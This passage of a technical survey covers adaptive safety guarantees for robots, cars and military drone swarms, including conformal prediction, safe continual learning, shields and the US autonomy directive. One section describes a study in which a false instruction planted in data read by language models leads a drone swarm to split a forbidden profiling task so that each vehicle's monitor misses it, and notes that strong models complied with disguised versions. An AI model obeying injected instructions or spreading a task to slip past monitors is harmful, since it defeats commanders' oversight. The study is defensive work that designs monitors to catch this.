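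Waymo reportedly plans to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars. At five times the mileage, a situation that now arises once a year would arise about every ten weeks.

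## Controllers and predictions that adjust as the environment changes

Waymo took eight weeks to install a fix for the school-bus fault after its monitoring first detected the fault. A controller that measures its own errors and adjusts its margins while driving could react within seconds, but its safety proof must also cover the rule that adjusts the margins. Such a rule usually needs some evidence of a change before it can respond, so its value depends on how fast the environment changes.

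### Prediction regions from past errors

A delivery robot crossing a square among pedestrians may use a neural network to predict where each person will be in one second, but the network gives no reliable indication of how far off each prediction may be. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with any predictor, computes a region around each prediction that should contain the person's real position with a chosen probability.

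Designers run the predictor on trips that they kept out of its training data and note the largest error on each trip. They then sort these errors from smallest to largest. For *K* trips and an accepted miss rate ε, the radius of the region is the error at position

(*K* + 1) × (1 − ε),

rounded up. With 99 trips and a miss rate of 0.1, this is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.6 m, the robot treats everything within 0.6 m of each predicted position as occupied. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) combines such regions with model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

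The guarantee holds without any knowledge of how people walk, provided the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the old trips and the new one is equally likely. The new trip's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90.

Guaranteeing a low miss rate takes a lot of data. If designers want at most one miss in 1,000 but have fewer than 999 trips, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the region becomes infinite. The 90 per cent is also an average over all the sets of trips that designers might have recorded, and an unlucky set gives too small a radius. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a formula that allows for this. With 250 trips at a nominal 90 per cent, it gives designers 99 per cent confidence only that coverage is at least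 about 85 per cent.

Exchangeability fails when behaviour changes. Suppose it starts to rain, people hurry, and every prediction error doubles. The 0.6 m region now works only on trips where the largest error would have been under 0.3 m in dry weather. If the largest error exceeded 0.3 m on half of the dry trips, the region now fails on half of all trips instead of one in ten. The robot can also cause the change. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pedestrian who stops because a robot has come too close. The paper points out that the earlier planner assumed people's behaviour would neither change nor depend on the robot.

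### Adjusting the error level during the trip

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption of exchangeable data. Their method still picks an error from a sorted list of past ones, but after every prediction it changes how far down the list it looks. If α is the target miss rate and α*ₜ* is the error level in use at step *t*, the update is

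α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − miss*ₜ*),

where miss*ₜ* is 1 if the person was outside the region and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size.

Take a target and a starting level of 0.1, with a step size of 0.05. Each hit raises the level by 0.005, which shrinks the region slightly. Each miss lowers it by 0.045, which enlarges the region and cancels nine hits. Three misses in a row at the start would take the level to −0.035. Below zero the region is infinite, so the next prediction can't miss. (A real obstacle can only accelerate so hard, and Dixit and colleagues use the largest error this allows instead of an infinite region.)

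The long-run guarantee follows from simple bookkeeping. Below a level of zero, the next step must be a hit, and above one the region is empty, so the next step must be a miss. The level therefore never leaves the range from −γ to 1 + γ, which is possible only if hits and misses stay close to nine to one. After *T* steps, the average miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (*T*γ).

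For 1,000 steps in the example, this is 0.95 / 50 = 0.019. The bound allows up to 119 misses and holds for any sequence of events, even if the pedestrians are trying to defeat the predictor. Dixit and colleagues calculate the upper and lower limits separately, which reduces the maximum to 103 misses.

Those misses may come close together even when the average over all 1,000 steps satisfies the bound. At ten predictions a second, 1,000 steps take 100 seconds. In the worst case, the prediction errors shrink steadily for the first 18 seconds, every prediction is a hit, and the level climbs to about 1, where the region has almost no width. If people then change their behaviour, 23 predictions in a row can miss before the region becomes infinite. In those 2.3 seconds, someone running at 3 m/s covers about 7 m.

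A miss means only that somebody was outside the predicted region, and most misses will harm nobody. But the guarantee holds only on average over time, and *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the original guarantee. For example, it could not give an AI planner's gate setwise soundness, which limits the risk in each decision.

The step size determines how quickly the method reacts. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments because larger steps make the region swing between too large and too small. At that setting, the region would take 23 misses instead of three to grow from its starting level to infinite size. They tested the method on daily share prices. During the 2008 financial crisis, regions with a fixed error level failed to cover the swings in the shares of Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, while the adaptive version stayed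 close to its 90 per cent target. The adaptive version also performed well on the other 11 shares they examined. Around a pedestrian, however, the method may have only a second to adjust, rather than the months it has with share prices.

### A drone avoiding a frisbee

Dixit and colleagues put the adaptive regions into a planner for a simulated drone avoiding a flying frisbee. The planner runs 20 times a second and looks ten steps, or half a second, ahead. The planner can't check a half-second prediction until half a second has passed, so the region for that prediction depends on how well the planner was predicting half a second ago. The theorem avoids this problem by covering only predictions for the next step, 0.05 seconds ahead.

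It guarantees that the probability of keeping a safe distance, averaged over the flight, is at least the target minus a term that shrinks as the flight gets longer. It also requires the planner to find an acceptable path at every step. In 1,000 simulated frisbee throws for each setting, the planner did so in 84 per cent of throws at a target failure rate of 2.5 per cent, and in 81 per cent at a target of 5 per cent. In those throws, the drone avoided the frisbee 99.2 and 100 per cent of the time, respectively.

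The benefit was that the drone flew less cautiously. At the stricter setting, its closest distance to the frisbee averaged about a fifth of what an older, more cautious method needed. The older method found a path in 87 per cent of throws, and a standard Kalman filter, which estimates motion from noisy measurements, did so in 97 per cent. Dixit and colleagues' planner got stuck in 16 to 19 per cent of throws, which they attribute to regions that suddenly change size when the step size is too large. They suggest adding a backup controller for these moments, a part of the Simplex architecture that their design leaves out. Without one, the theorem gives no guarantee for the throws in which the planner gets stuck.

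### When other people react to the robot

When a robot keeps a wider margin, its movements change and people around it respond differently, so the prediction errors its designers used to calculate the margin no longer apply. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem, because updating the controller with new calibration data changes the data again.

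Binny and Dixit repeat the calibration until the margin hardly changes from one round to the next. In each round, they run the robot with its current margin, record a fresh set of trips, calculate a new margin, and move the current one most of the way towards it.

The margins are sure to settle if people react mildly enough. Suppose each metre added to the margin shifts other people's paths by at most 0.5 m, and the calculated margin changes by no more than the paths do. If the robot adopts each new margin in full, every round at least halves the remaining error. A margin that starts 0.8 m too narrow is within 0.05 m of its final value after four rounds. If each added metre shifted people's paths by 1.2 m, the theorem would not apply, and the margins might never settle.

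Binny and Dixit tested this with simulated vehicles that start on a circle and cross to roughly opposite points. They compared the repeated procedure with a single calibration that used the same total number of trips. A trip counted as successful if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and no vehicles collided.

| Method | Two vehicles: misses (target 15%) | Two vehicles: successful trips | Three vehicles: misses (target 10%) | Three vehicles: successful trips |
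|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin for prediction error | – | 57% | – | 24.5% |
| One calibration | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated calibration with a retrained predictor | 4.1% | 97% | 7.1% | 97% |

With two vehicles, only one of which used conformal margins, the single calibration was far too cautious, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. With three vehicles, all using margins, it was not cautious enough, and the regions missed four times as often as they should have. Designers therefore can't correct for people's reactions just by slightly enlarging the margin, since they may not know whether it is too large or too small.

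Repeating the calibration helped in both cases, but without retraining it slightly exceeded the 10 per cent target with three vehicles. Its margins also began to drift again when Binny and Dixit continued past the stopping point. Once the margins have settled, the guarantee covers a new trip with the chosen probability, but it does not account for changes during the trip. Each of the four rounds took 250 trips to calibrate, so a real fleet might need days, and the guarantee would not apply during that time.

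Another option is to allow for the shift in advance. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) uses a diffusion model, a type of generative AI, to help predict behaviour in an environment that differs from the training data, and makes the prediction regions robust to the model's errors. The method kept a simulated robot safe under several kinds of shift. The guarantee for such regions holds only while the real behaviour stays within a set distance of the data used to build them.

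### Learning to move again without forgetting the limits

Wider margins won't help a robot that has lost a leg, because it has to learn a new way to walk. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, studied whether learning controllers can do this repeatedly while staying within safety limits and without losing what they learned before. They built three simulated tests:

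- **A two-legged "half-cheetah"** earns reward for running but should stay below 3.2 m/s.
- **A four-legged "ant"** does the same with a limit of 2.6 m/s.
- **A robot arm** closes a tap, pushes a button and shuts a drawer, then repeats the sequence, and should not tip over a coffee mug standing in the way.

The running robots go through a sequence of damage and repair: intact, back legs missing, intact, front legs missing, back legs missing, intact, front legs missing, intact. The half-cheetah has only one leg at each end, so it loses one at a time. Each stage lasts a million time steps.

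Coursey and colleagues compared eight methods. PPO is a standard learning algorithm with no specific mechanism for safety or memory. CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID try to keep violations below a limit. Experience replay mixes old data into new training, while elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the parts of the network that mattered most in earlier tasks. Their own two methods are Safe EWC, which adds a penalty for violations to the reward, and CF-EWC, which protects parts of the network less if they were associated with violations.

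The table gives averages over five training runs. Forgetting is the share of its progress on a task that a robot loses by the time it returns to that task. The half-cheetah's violation cost rises by one for every step above the speed limit, and the arm's violation cost rises with the tilt of the mug.

| Method | Half-cheetah: reward | Half-cheetah: forgetting | Half-cheetah: violation cost | Arm: tasks completed | Arm: violation cost |
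|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 | 12% | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.17 | 667 | – | – |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 | 79% | 126,259 |

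Safe EWC did best on the half-cheetah, with the fewest violations and little forgetting. Experience replay forgot slightly less, but it barely learned to run, and moving slowly makes it easier to stay under the speed limit. On the arm, Safe EWC avoided spills mostly because it failed to do the task.

Coursey and colleagues conclude that keeping a robot safe conflicts with preserving what it has learned. CPO kept violations low on the half-cheetah but lost 59 per cent of its progress between visits to a task. EWC preserves whatever behaviour earned reward, including running too fast. On the ant, adding EWC to PPO increased the reward from 3,282 to 3,645 and the violation cost from 9,181 to 11,062. CF-EWC was meant to let the robot unlearn unsafe behaviour, but violations stayed about as high as with EWC.

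The arm experiment shows why retaining skills is not enough for safety. CPO suddenly tipped the mug far more often when the task changed from the tap to the button, and again when the button task returned, although the rule about the mug had not changed. Safe EWC avoided these spikes on the arm. But Coursey and colleagues' plots of a whole training sequence show that violations rose at the start of a new task for CPO, Safe EWC and PPO with EWC, which is when a real robot would most need its limits to hold.

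In one of their smaller experiments, Coursey and colleagues moved Safe EWC's penalty from the reward to the training loss, the quantity that the learning algorithm minimises. Violations rose, and the published results match to the last digit those of PPO with EWC, which has no safety penalty. The penalty may therefore have had no effect on the network at all, although they attribute the rise to a penalty that was too weak compared with the other terms.

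None of these methods has a guarantee that would still hold after a change, so the evidence for them is entirely experimental. The constraints were soft, meaning that a violation was penalized but did not end the run, and the aim was to keep violations low on average. The learning algorithms also had information about when each task changed. A real robot would have to detect the damage itself, and gradual wear is harder to notice than a missing leg. These robots had a million steps to adjust to each change, and they violated the constraints while adjusting. That may be acceptable in a simulator or a padded laboratory. On a road, a verified backup controller would have to keep the car safe during the relearning, and it would need an accurate model of the damage to do so.

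### Constraints set from a forecast

A controller could avoid some of these early violations by tightening its limits before conditions change. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes a safety layer called LILAC+ that does this. LILAC+ describes the driving context by traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise, and forecasts how that context will develop. It then adjusts the car's limits in three ways.

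The forecast first sets the required gaps, the closing speed and the minimum time to collision, so the car keeps a longer gap if it expects dense traffic. LILAC+ also estimates whether the car can adapt in time, using the ratio

ρ = forecast rate of change / rate of change the car can handle.

If ρ is above 1, the limits tighten further. The software estimates how much change the car can handle from the largest recent change after which the car returned to acceptable driving without using its fallback. Finally, LILAC+ turns a safety budget for the whole trip into an allowance for each step. If 10 units of safety cost remain for 100 steps, the basic allowance is 0.1 per step. A high predicted risk or a ρ above 1 reduces this allowance. With both weights in the formula set to 1, a risk score of 1 and a ρ of 2 would cut it to a third, or about 0.03.

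Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ on a simulated car merging onto a highway, in the same simulator that Prebet and colleagues used for their highway proofs. Under the strongest changes in traffic, the results over 30 runs were:

| Method | Average violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints produced most of the improvement, removing 97 per cent of the violations. LILAC+ removed two thirds of the rest for an 8 per cent loss of reward, which is still worthwhile if the violations are serious. However, its detector read the current context directly from the simulator, which a real car could not do. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of adjusting the limits when the traffic density and the aggressiveness of other drivers are already known.

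At every step, LILAC+ guarantees that the car takes an action that satisfies all the current limits, provided at least one exists. This makes the car safe only if the limits suit the real conditions, which requires accurate identification of the context, a good forecast and changes that are not too abrupt. The forecaster counts how often one context has followed another and is biased towards predicting no change. It can therefore predict a rush hour that fits a pattern in its past data, but it would probably be late to predict a sudden hailstorm. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that strict safety cannot be guaranteed when the forecast is wrong or no acceptable action exists.

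*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a related method that works without direct access to the simulator's settings. The method infers the context from the first moments of each drive and uses conformal prediction to put a region around its forecast of the context. It predicts a pessimistic value for the car's clearance from other vehicles and accepts only actions that keep this value positive throughout the region.

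The theorem gives a probability of at least

1 − α − *nq*

that the car keeps its clearance for the next *n* steps, where α is the chance that the context is outside its region and *q* is the chance that a clearance prediction is too optimistic. With both at 1 per cent, the probability of staying safe for ten steps is at least 89 per cent. The paper extends this to longer drives by adding up the risk of each block of ten steps. After 100 steps the total is 110 per cent, so the theorem no longer promises anything. To keep the total for 600 steps below 1 per cent, each block could contribute no more than about 0.017 per cent.

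The measured results were much better than this bound. When the context had a 30 per cent chance of changing between drives, the collision rate was 17.5 per cent without a safety layer, 6.7 per cent with fixed constraints and 0.2 per cent with the full method. Removing the conformal region from the full method raised the rate to 2.0 per cent, so allowing for forecast error accounted for much of the final improvement. The full method also let the car pass closer to other vehicles than fixed constraints did. These figures come from simulated merging with three random seeds per algorithm, so they are weak evidence about the rare collisions that matter on a real highway.

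The setup keeps the context fixed during each drive. The method handled context changes before every second drive on average, but the theorem doesn't cover changes during a drive, such as a road freezing halfway through. The conformal region also reintroduces the original problem, because it is calibrated on earlier drives and the next drive may not resemble them. Tomashevskiy recalibrates on recent drives to follow slow drift, but the theorem assumes the region is accurate.

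### Safe regions for the path ahead

The methods above learn or forecast what the limits should be. When engineers know which conditions can vary, it is more reliable to prove the backup controller safe for each condition in advance and look up the right result during operation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* does this for a small delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path as the sharpness of the path's bends varies.

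The engineers divide the possible curvatures into narrow ranges. For each range, a program computes the combinations of sideways error and heading error from which the backup controller can return to the path without straying more than 1 m. This took about 100 minutes for one controller on a laptop. While driving, the robot estimates which curvatures it may meet before it could finish recovering, and keeps only the states that are recoverable for all of them. A monitor that allowed for every possible curvature would have a smaller recoverable region and would interrupt the advanced controller more often.

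The lookup took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, within a 50-millisecond control cycle, so the robot can change its safe region 20 times a second. The robot also keeps every range available throughout the trip, whereas the algorithm that chooses among verified car models permanently discards models that don't fit.

The robot has two backup controllers. One drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, and the other drives at 1.5 m/s and usually recovers faster. The monitor can start with the slower controller and switch to the faster one once the robot has moved back into the faster controller's region.

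Within the model, the guarantee holds at every step. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, the engineers reversed the robot's steering for three seconds, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m. The monitor checked only one step, or 0.05 seconds, ahead.

On the real robot, the same one-step check let it stray by as much as 11.4 m. Its wheels slip and its motors take time to respond, and the model leaves these out. The engineers compensated by making the monitor look further ahead:

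| Look-ahead | Largest deviation on the real robot |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m |

Only the longest look-ahead kept the robot within 1 m in every set-up. That value came from testing several look-aheads on circular paths rather than from the proof, so the safety of the real robot is an experimental result, even though the region has a proof. A heavier load or wet paving might need a longer look-ahead.

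The curvature estimate adds another assumption. The robot estimates curvature by fitting a circle to nearby points on its path. Using many points smooths out noise but can make a sharp corner look gentler than it is, which leads the robot to select a region that is too large. With fewer points, the robot detects the corner but also raises false alarms. The engineers chose many points for the real robot.

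With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, they let a neural network trained on human driving steer the robot round an urban test track. It needed about one brief intervention per run, at the final sharp bend, and stayed within 0.42 m of the path in all three runs. They suggest including wheel slip, motor delay and acceleration limits in the offline calculation, so that a proof could replace the look-ahead they found by trial and error.

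## Battlefields: drone swarms, adversaries, and limits on area and time

An enemy, unlike a pedestrian reacting to a delivery robot, tries to make the machine's predictions fail. Armed forces jam radio links, send false signals to sensors, and change tactics once they have seen how a machine behaves. How often something happened in the past is a poor guide to the next encounter, because the enemy helps choose it.

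### What an adversary changes

Suppose a drone's check on its satellite navigation catches 99 per cent of the false signals caused by random faults. An enemy who finds a signal that the check misses can send that signal every time, and the check will then catch none. If all the drones in a swarm run the same software, the signal works against all of them.

The war in Ukraine has shown how quickly a weapon's performance can collapse. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told a congressional subcommittee in March 2024 that Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, was about 70 per cent effective when Ukraine first used it and 6 per cent effective six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. A trial of 1,000 shells in the first week would have measured the initial rate to within about 3 percentage points, but six weeks later that estimate would have been 64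 points too high. As jamming spread, Russian units also began in 2024 to fly attack drones controlled through an optical fibre trailing back to the operator instead of by radio, and Ukrainian units did the same. Jammers don't work against these drones, so defenders turned to other measures such as nets over roads.

Worst-case proofs are more reliable against an adversary than statistical guarantees. The highway controller's proof covers any braking by the car ahead up to a physical maximum, whether that driver is careless or hostile. An enemy can defeat the proof only by doing something outside the model, such as blinding a sensor, while a statistical guarantee can fail even if the enemy stays within the model. The adaptive prediction regions of Gibbs and Candès limit misses over the long run for any sequence of events, but an opponent can still choose when those misses happen.

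### Rules that only a whole swarm can break

Several machines working together can also break a rule that each of them obeys. Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, study a simulated surveillance swarm of three aircraft and one ground vehicle. On each, a large language model turns the commander's orders into structured actions. A conventional controller carries them out and handles navigation and collision avoidance. The monitors check three mission rules:

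- The swarm must not collect all four kinds of information that make up a complete profile of a protected site, unless command has approved it.
- The swarm's total radio transmissions must stay within a budget, which makes it harder for an enemy to detect.
- No vehicle may enter a sensitive zone without prior authorisation.

In the test scenario, an enemy plants a false instruction in data that the language models read during the mission. The models then divide a forbidden task, building a profile, among the vehicles. Each vehicle collects one kind of information, which its own rules allow. A monitor on that vehicle detects one permitted action but cannot detect that three other actions complete the profile.

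The transmission budget has the same structure. In one test, each vehicle may send up to 500 bytes and the swarm up to 900. If four vehicles send 300 bytes each, they all stay within their own limits, but their total of 1,200 exceeds the swarm's. If two vehicles split the same traffic equally, each would send 600 bytes and its own monitor would detect the violation. The entry rule depends on whether someone else issued an authorisation earlier, so a vehicle's record of its own movements isn't enough to check it.

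Kekatos and colleagues therefore add monitors at two higher levels. A squad coordinator combines reports from nearby vehicles, and a mission monitor combines reports from the whole swarm. When the mission monitor detects a violation, it also lists the vehicles and events that caused it.

A better language model would not remove the need for this. Kekatos and colleagues cite a separate study that tried the same kind of attack on seven models. Weaker models complied, and the strongest refused the overt request but complied with some disguised versions of it.

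### Verdicts when communications fail

The mission monitor depends on reports that an enemy can jam. If one of the four vehicles above goes silent, the remaining reports add up to 900 bytes, and the swarm appears to be within its budget.

To avoid this mistake, each verdict includes both a finding (violation, no violation or unknown) and the completeness of the evidence. A finding of "violation" stands if the reports that prove it have arrived, even if others are missing. A finding of "no violation" based on incomplete evidence becomes "unknown".

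This requires the monitor to detect missing data. Every event has a number, so a lost report leaves a gap in the sequence. The squad coordinator gives each report a trusted time stamp, which preserves the order of events, and stores the report until the mission monitor has received it. The mission monitor's clock ticks once a second even when no messages arrive, so a jammed vehicle appears as a missing stream rather than an idle one.

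The designers still have to decide how long a vehicle may be silent before the monitor raises an alert. With a limit of 2 seconds, the monitor raised about three false alerts per mission. With a limit of 10 seconds, it raised none but took about 9 seconds to detect jamming. The designers chose 5 seconds, and the monitor then raised one false alert every two missions and detected jamming in about 4 seconds.

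The main experiment contained three violations, one of each rule. The table shows how many each system detected.

| Monitoring | No faults | One report lost | One vehicle jammed | False all-clears in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monitor on each vehicle | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 9 |
| Central monitor that ignores missing reports | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 |
| Monitor that tracks missing reports | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3, 1 unknown | 1 of 3, 2 unknown | 0 |

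In 500 randomised missions with a lost report, the central monitor wrongly cleared the swarm every time, while the new monitor never did. Kekatos and colleagues caution that these figures come from controlled tests of the design and do not measure accuracy in the field. A check of 1,000 vehicles took 1.2 milliseconds, so computing time is not an obstacle.

Their argument that a reported violation is always real assumes that lost messages only remove events. This works for the transmission budget but not for the other two violations, which an authorisation cancels. If the authorisation message is lost, a permitted entry looks like a forbidden one, so the monitor would raise a false alarm rather than miss a real violation. Replays of a permitted mission produced no false violations, so the faults in those tests did not trigger the problem. To rule it out, the monitor would have to check for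 gaps in the authorisation messages before reporting a violation.

The framework also assumes that the enemy cannot impersonate a vehicle or tamper with the monitors. In an extra experiment, vehicles under-reported their transmissions. An independent radio sensor detected the under-reporting, and jamming that sensor changed the verdict to "unknown". The rules cover one mission at a time, so an enemy can evade them by spreading activity over several missions.

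This monitor reports the forbidden profile only after the last piece has been collected, so unlike a Simplex monitor, it can't prevent anything by itself. An enemy with a strong enough jammer can also turn every all-clear into "unknown". Kekatos and colleagues expect the commander to respond by holding the swarm back or giving it another task, but a jammed vehicle can't receive that order. It would need its own backup behaviour for lost contact, such as flying home without collecting more information.

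### Obligations that justify one another

A swarm could avoid joint violations if each member had a shield that blocked its unsafe actions, but shields designed separately tend to block too much.

Suppose two drones need to use a corridor that is wide enough for only one. A shield that allows an action only if it is safe whatever the other drone does will keep both drones out forever. Both can use the corridor if drone B is obliged to stay out until drone A has left, and A is obliged not to return after leaving. A can then enter first because B must wait, and B can enter later because A must stay away, so the two never meet in the corridor.

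Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turn such obligations into shields for agents that learn by trial and error. They write the obligations in a temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always" and "until", and a program compiles them:

1. It translates each obligation into a small automaton that tracks the obligation and enters a bad state once nothing can repair a breach.
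2. It combines the automata with a model of the environment. A combined state records, for example, where both drones are and how each obligation stands.
3. It deletes every combined state in which an obligation has failed.
4. It looks for a separate list of actions for each agent such that *every* combination of listed actions leads to a state that remains. If a state has no such lists, the program deletes it. It repeats this step until nothing more needs deleting.
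5. It certifies the contract if the starting state remains and the obligations together imply the rule for the whole team.

During operation, each agent chooses freely from its own list.

Circular contracts can let both sides fail together, but the shields prevent this by enforcing both obligations at once. If the team is in a remaining state, every permitted combination of actions leads to another remaining state, so by induction the obligations hold throughout. The agents don't need to communicate during operation as long as each can work out its current list of permitted actions from what it observes, which is useful under jamming.

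One of the six test environments shows what the obligations add. A runner must cross a grid through two doors, and each door stays open only while another agent stands on a plate. The safety rule is that the runner must have a way back until it reaches the goal. With separate shields, the runner can't enter a doorway, because the agent on the plate might leave. The contract requires those agents to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner can cross.

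In this and two other environments, no set of separate shields could enforce the team's rule. In the other three, contract shields earned more reward than separate ones and approached the results of a central controller that chose everyone's actions. The search for contracts can be laborious. For a line of cars, the program examined 12,001 candidates and certified 22. For the runner, it examined two and certified one, so that test is little evidence that the search can find useful contracts unaided. Another algorithm looks for the certified contract that earns the most reward, switching contracts only between training episodes. The safety proof covers the switching, but nothing guarantees that the algorithm finds the best contract.

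### An enemy outside the contract

The theorem of Adalat and colleagues applies when every agent picks from its certified list in a known, finite model. An enemy drone has no such list, and if one flies into the corridor while drone A is inside, A may crash even though A and B have both met their obligations.

Designers can model an opponent as part of the environment. In the car experiment, a lead car that the system doesn't control may brake, coast or accelerate, and the shields must handle every move the model allows. The opponent is then treated like the front car in the highway proof. But designers can't assume that an opponent will meet any obligation, so the shields again have to be as cautious as separate ones, and the guarantee doesn't cover moves missing from the model.

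An enemy can also break a contract by disabling one of its members. If someone shoots down the drone that holds a door open, the runner loses its way back even though every surviving agent has followed its list. Separate shields would have kept the runner out of the doorway. Contracts improve performance by making agents depend on one another, and on a battlefield each dependency is a possible target. Designers could add the loss of any one drone to the model, but the drones would then have to act more cautiously, and the proof would still cover only one loss.

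### Planning against a list of possible enemies

Engineers may not know how an enemy will behave, but they may be able to list the possibilities. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (Choi and Li, 2025) describes a planning method for an uncrewed aircraft that surveys a network of locations. Each location has one of several known types of threat, such as a radar that transmits continuously or one that switches on and off, but the aircraft doesn't know which. It alternates between observing and moving, and earns reward for information but loses reward when a threat detects it.

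At first, the planner keeps every type on the list for every location and chooses the action with the best worst-case result. After each observation, it updates the probability of each type by Bayes' rule and deletes the types that have become very unlikely. If one type becomes likely enough, the planner deletes all the others.

For example, suppose types A, B and C start out equally likely, and the aircraft repeatedly makes an observation that has a probability of 0.6 under A, 0.3 under B and 0.1 under C. The probability of C falls to 2.2 per cent after two observations and 0.4 per cent after three. If the planner deletes types below 1 per cent, it deletes C after the third observation.

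Deleting C from the list can change the plan. Suppose a powerful sensing mode earns 10 points against A and 5 against B but loses 40 against C, while a cautious mode earns 2 against all three. With C on the list, the powerful mode's worst case is −40, so the planner uses the cautious mode. Without C, the powerful mode's worst case is 5, so the planner switches to it.

Choi and Li simulated 100 missions of 2,000 steps over 12 locations, with three types of threat:

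| Planner | Reward for information | Detections by threats | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks the list as data arrive | 5,882 | 39 | 9,861 |
| Trusts the most likely type | 6,780 | 241 | −7,782 |
| Never shrinks the list | 1,488 | 90 | 191 |

The planner that kept its full list had more detections than the adaptive one. It always used the same cautious sensing mode, whereas the adaptive planner learned which mode suited each location. The adaptive planner's advantage was smaller when threats were less regular. It had 77 detections, compared with 88 for the planner that kept its full list and 109 for the one that assumed the most likely type.

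The guarantee is a lower limit on the expected reward, so individual missions can go badly even when it holds. It holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that the planner has deleted the true type at one or more locations. If the chance of deletion is 1 per cent at each of the 12 locations, δ could be as high as 12 per cent.

Choi and Li begin by observing that enemies' deceptive signals break the usual assumption that behaviour stays the same. But their theory gives each location one true type that never changes, and it does not model the threat as an opponent who makes decisions. An enemy could behave like type A for three observations and then like type C. By then the planner would have deleted C from its list of possible types and switched to the powerful mode, and it would lose 40 points each time it used that mode. New data couldn't restore C because the list can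 only shrink. Fulton and Platzer's algorithm for choosing among car models has the same weakness on ice, although ice, unlike an enemy, can't deliberately time a change for when the algorithm is confident.

Designers could add a fourth type that behaves like A at first and like C later. Until the switch, this type produces exactly the same data as A, so the planner could not tell them apart. As with the child behind the van, it would have to keep both possibilities on the list and stay cautious for the whole mission. Alternatively, the planner could assume a small chance of a change at every step and restore deleted types on that basis. That would help against an enemy who changes at random, but a deceptive enemy chooses when to change.

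### Making a battlefield less open

None of these methods can list everything an enemy might do. Commanders can instead limit where and how long a weapon may operate on its own, much as Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain.

Suppose a reconnaissance flight finds no civilians in a target area or within 5 km of its edge. If the survey was complete and civilian vehicles travel no faster than 20 m/s, none can reach the area from outside for about four minutes. During that time, the survey and the maximum speed justify the assumption that no civilians are present. A weapon that circles for an hour has to rely on recognising civilians who arrive after that.

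A short mission also gives an enemy less time to study the weapon and respond. But a short mission doesn't protect against a countermeasure prepared in advance, and people hidden in a cellar during the survey are still there when the weapon arrives. Limits on area and time bring the environment closer to semi-closed, but only to the extent that someone has checked it.

### The US directive

The US Department of Defense sets out its policy on autonomy in weapons in Directive 3000.09. The version issued on 25 January 2023, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons work as expected against adaptive adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". The 2012 version also mentioned adaptive adversaries, but it said that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, and it did not mention countermeasures. The newer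 wording is more accurate, because no test can ensure performance against countermeasures that an enemy has yet to invent. For example, a trial of Excalibur in its first week would have justified confidence in it for less than six weeks.

The 2012 text required weapons to complete an attack within a time that matched the commander's intentions. The 2023 version, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, adds the same requirement for geographic area. A weapon that can't keep to these limits must break off the attack or request operator input before continuing. This has the form of runtime assurance, with a monitored limit and a fallback. If jamming prevents the weapon from reaching its operator, it must be able to break off by itself. Designers also need to plan for where a drone comes down after breaking off, because it still has its explosive aboard.

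The directive sets no maximum time or area and leaves both to the commander. Breaking Defense reported that experts saw no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons in the 2023 revision. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

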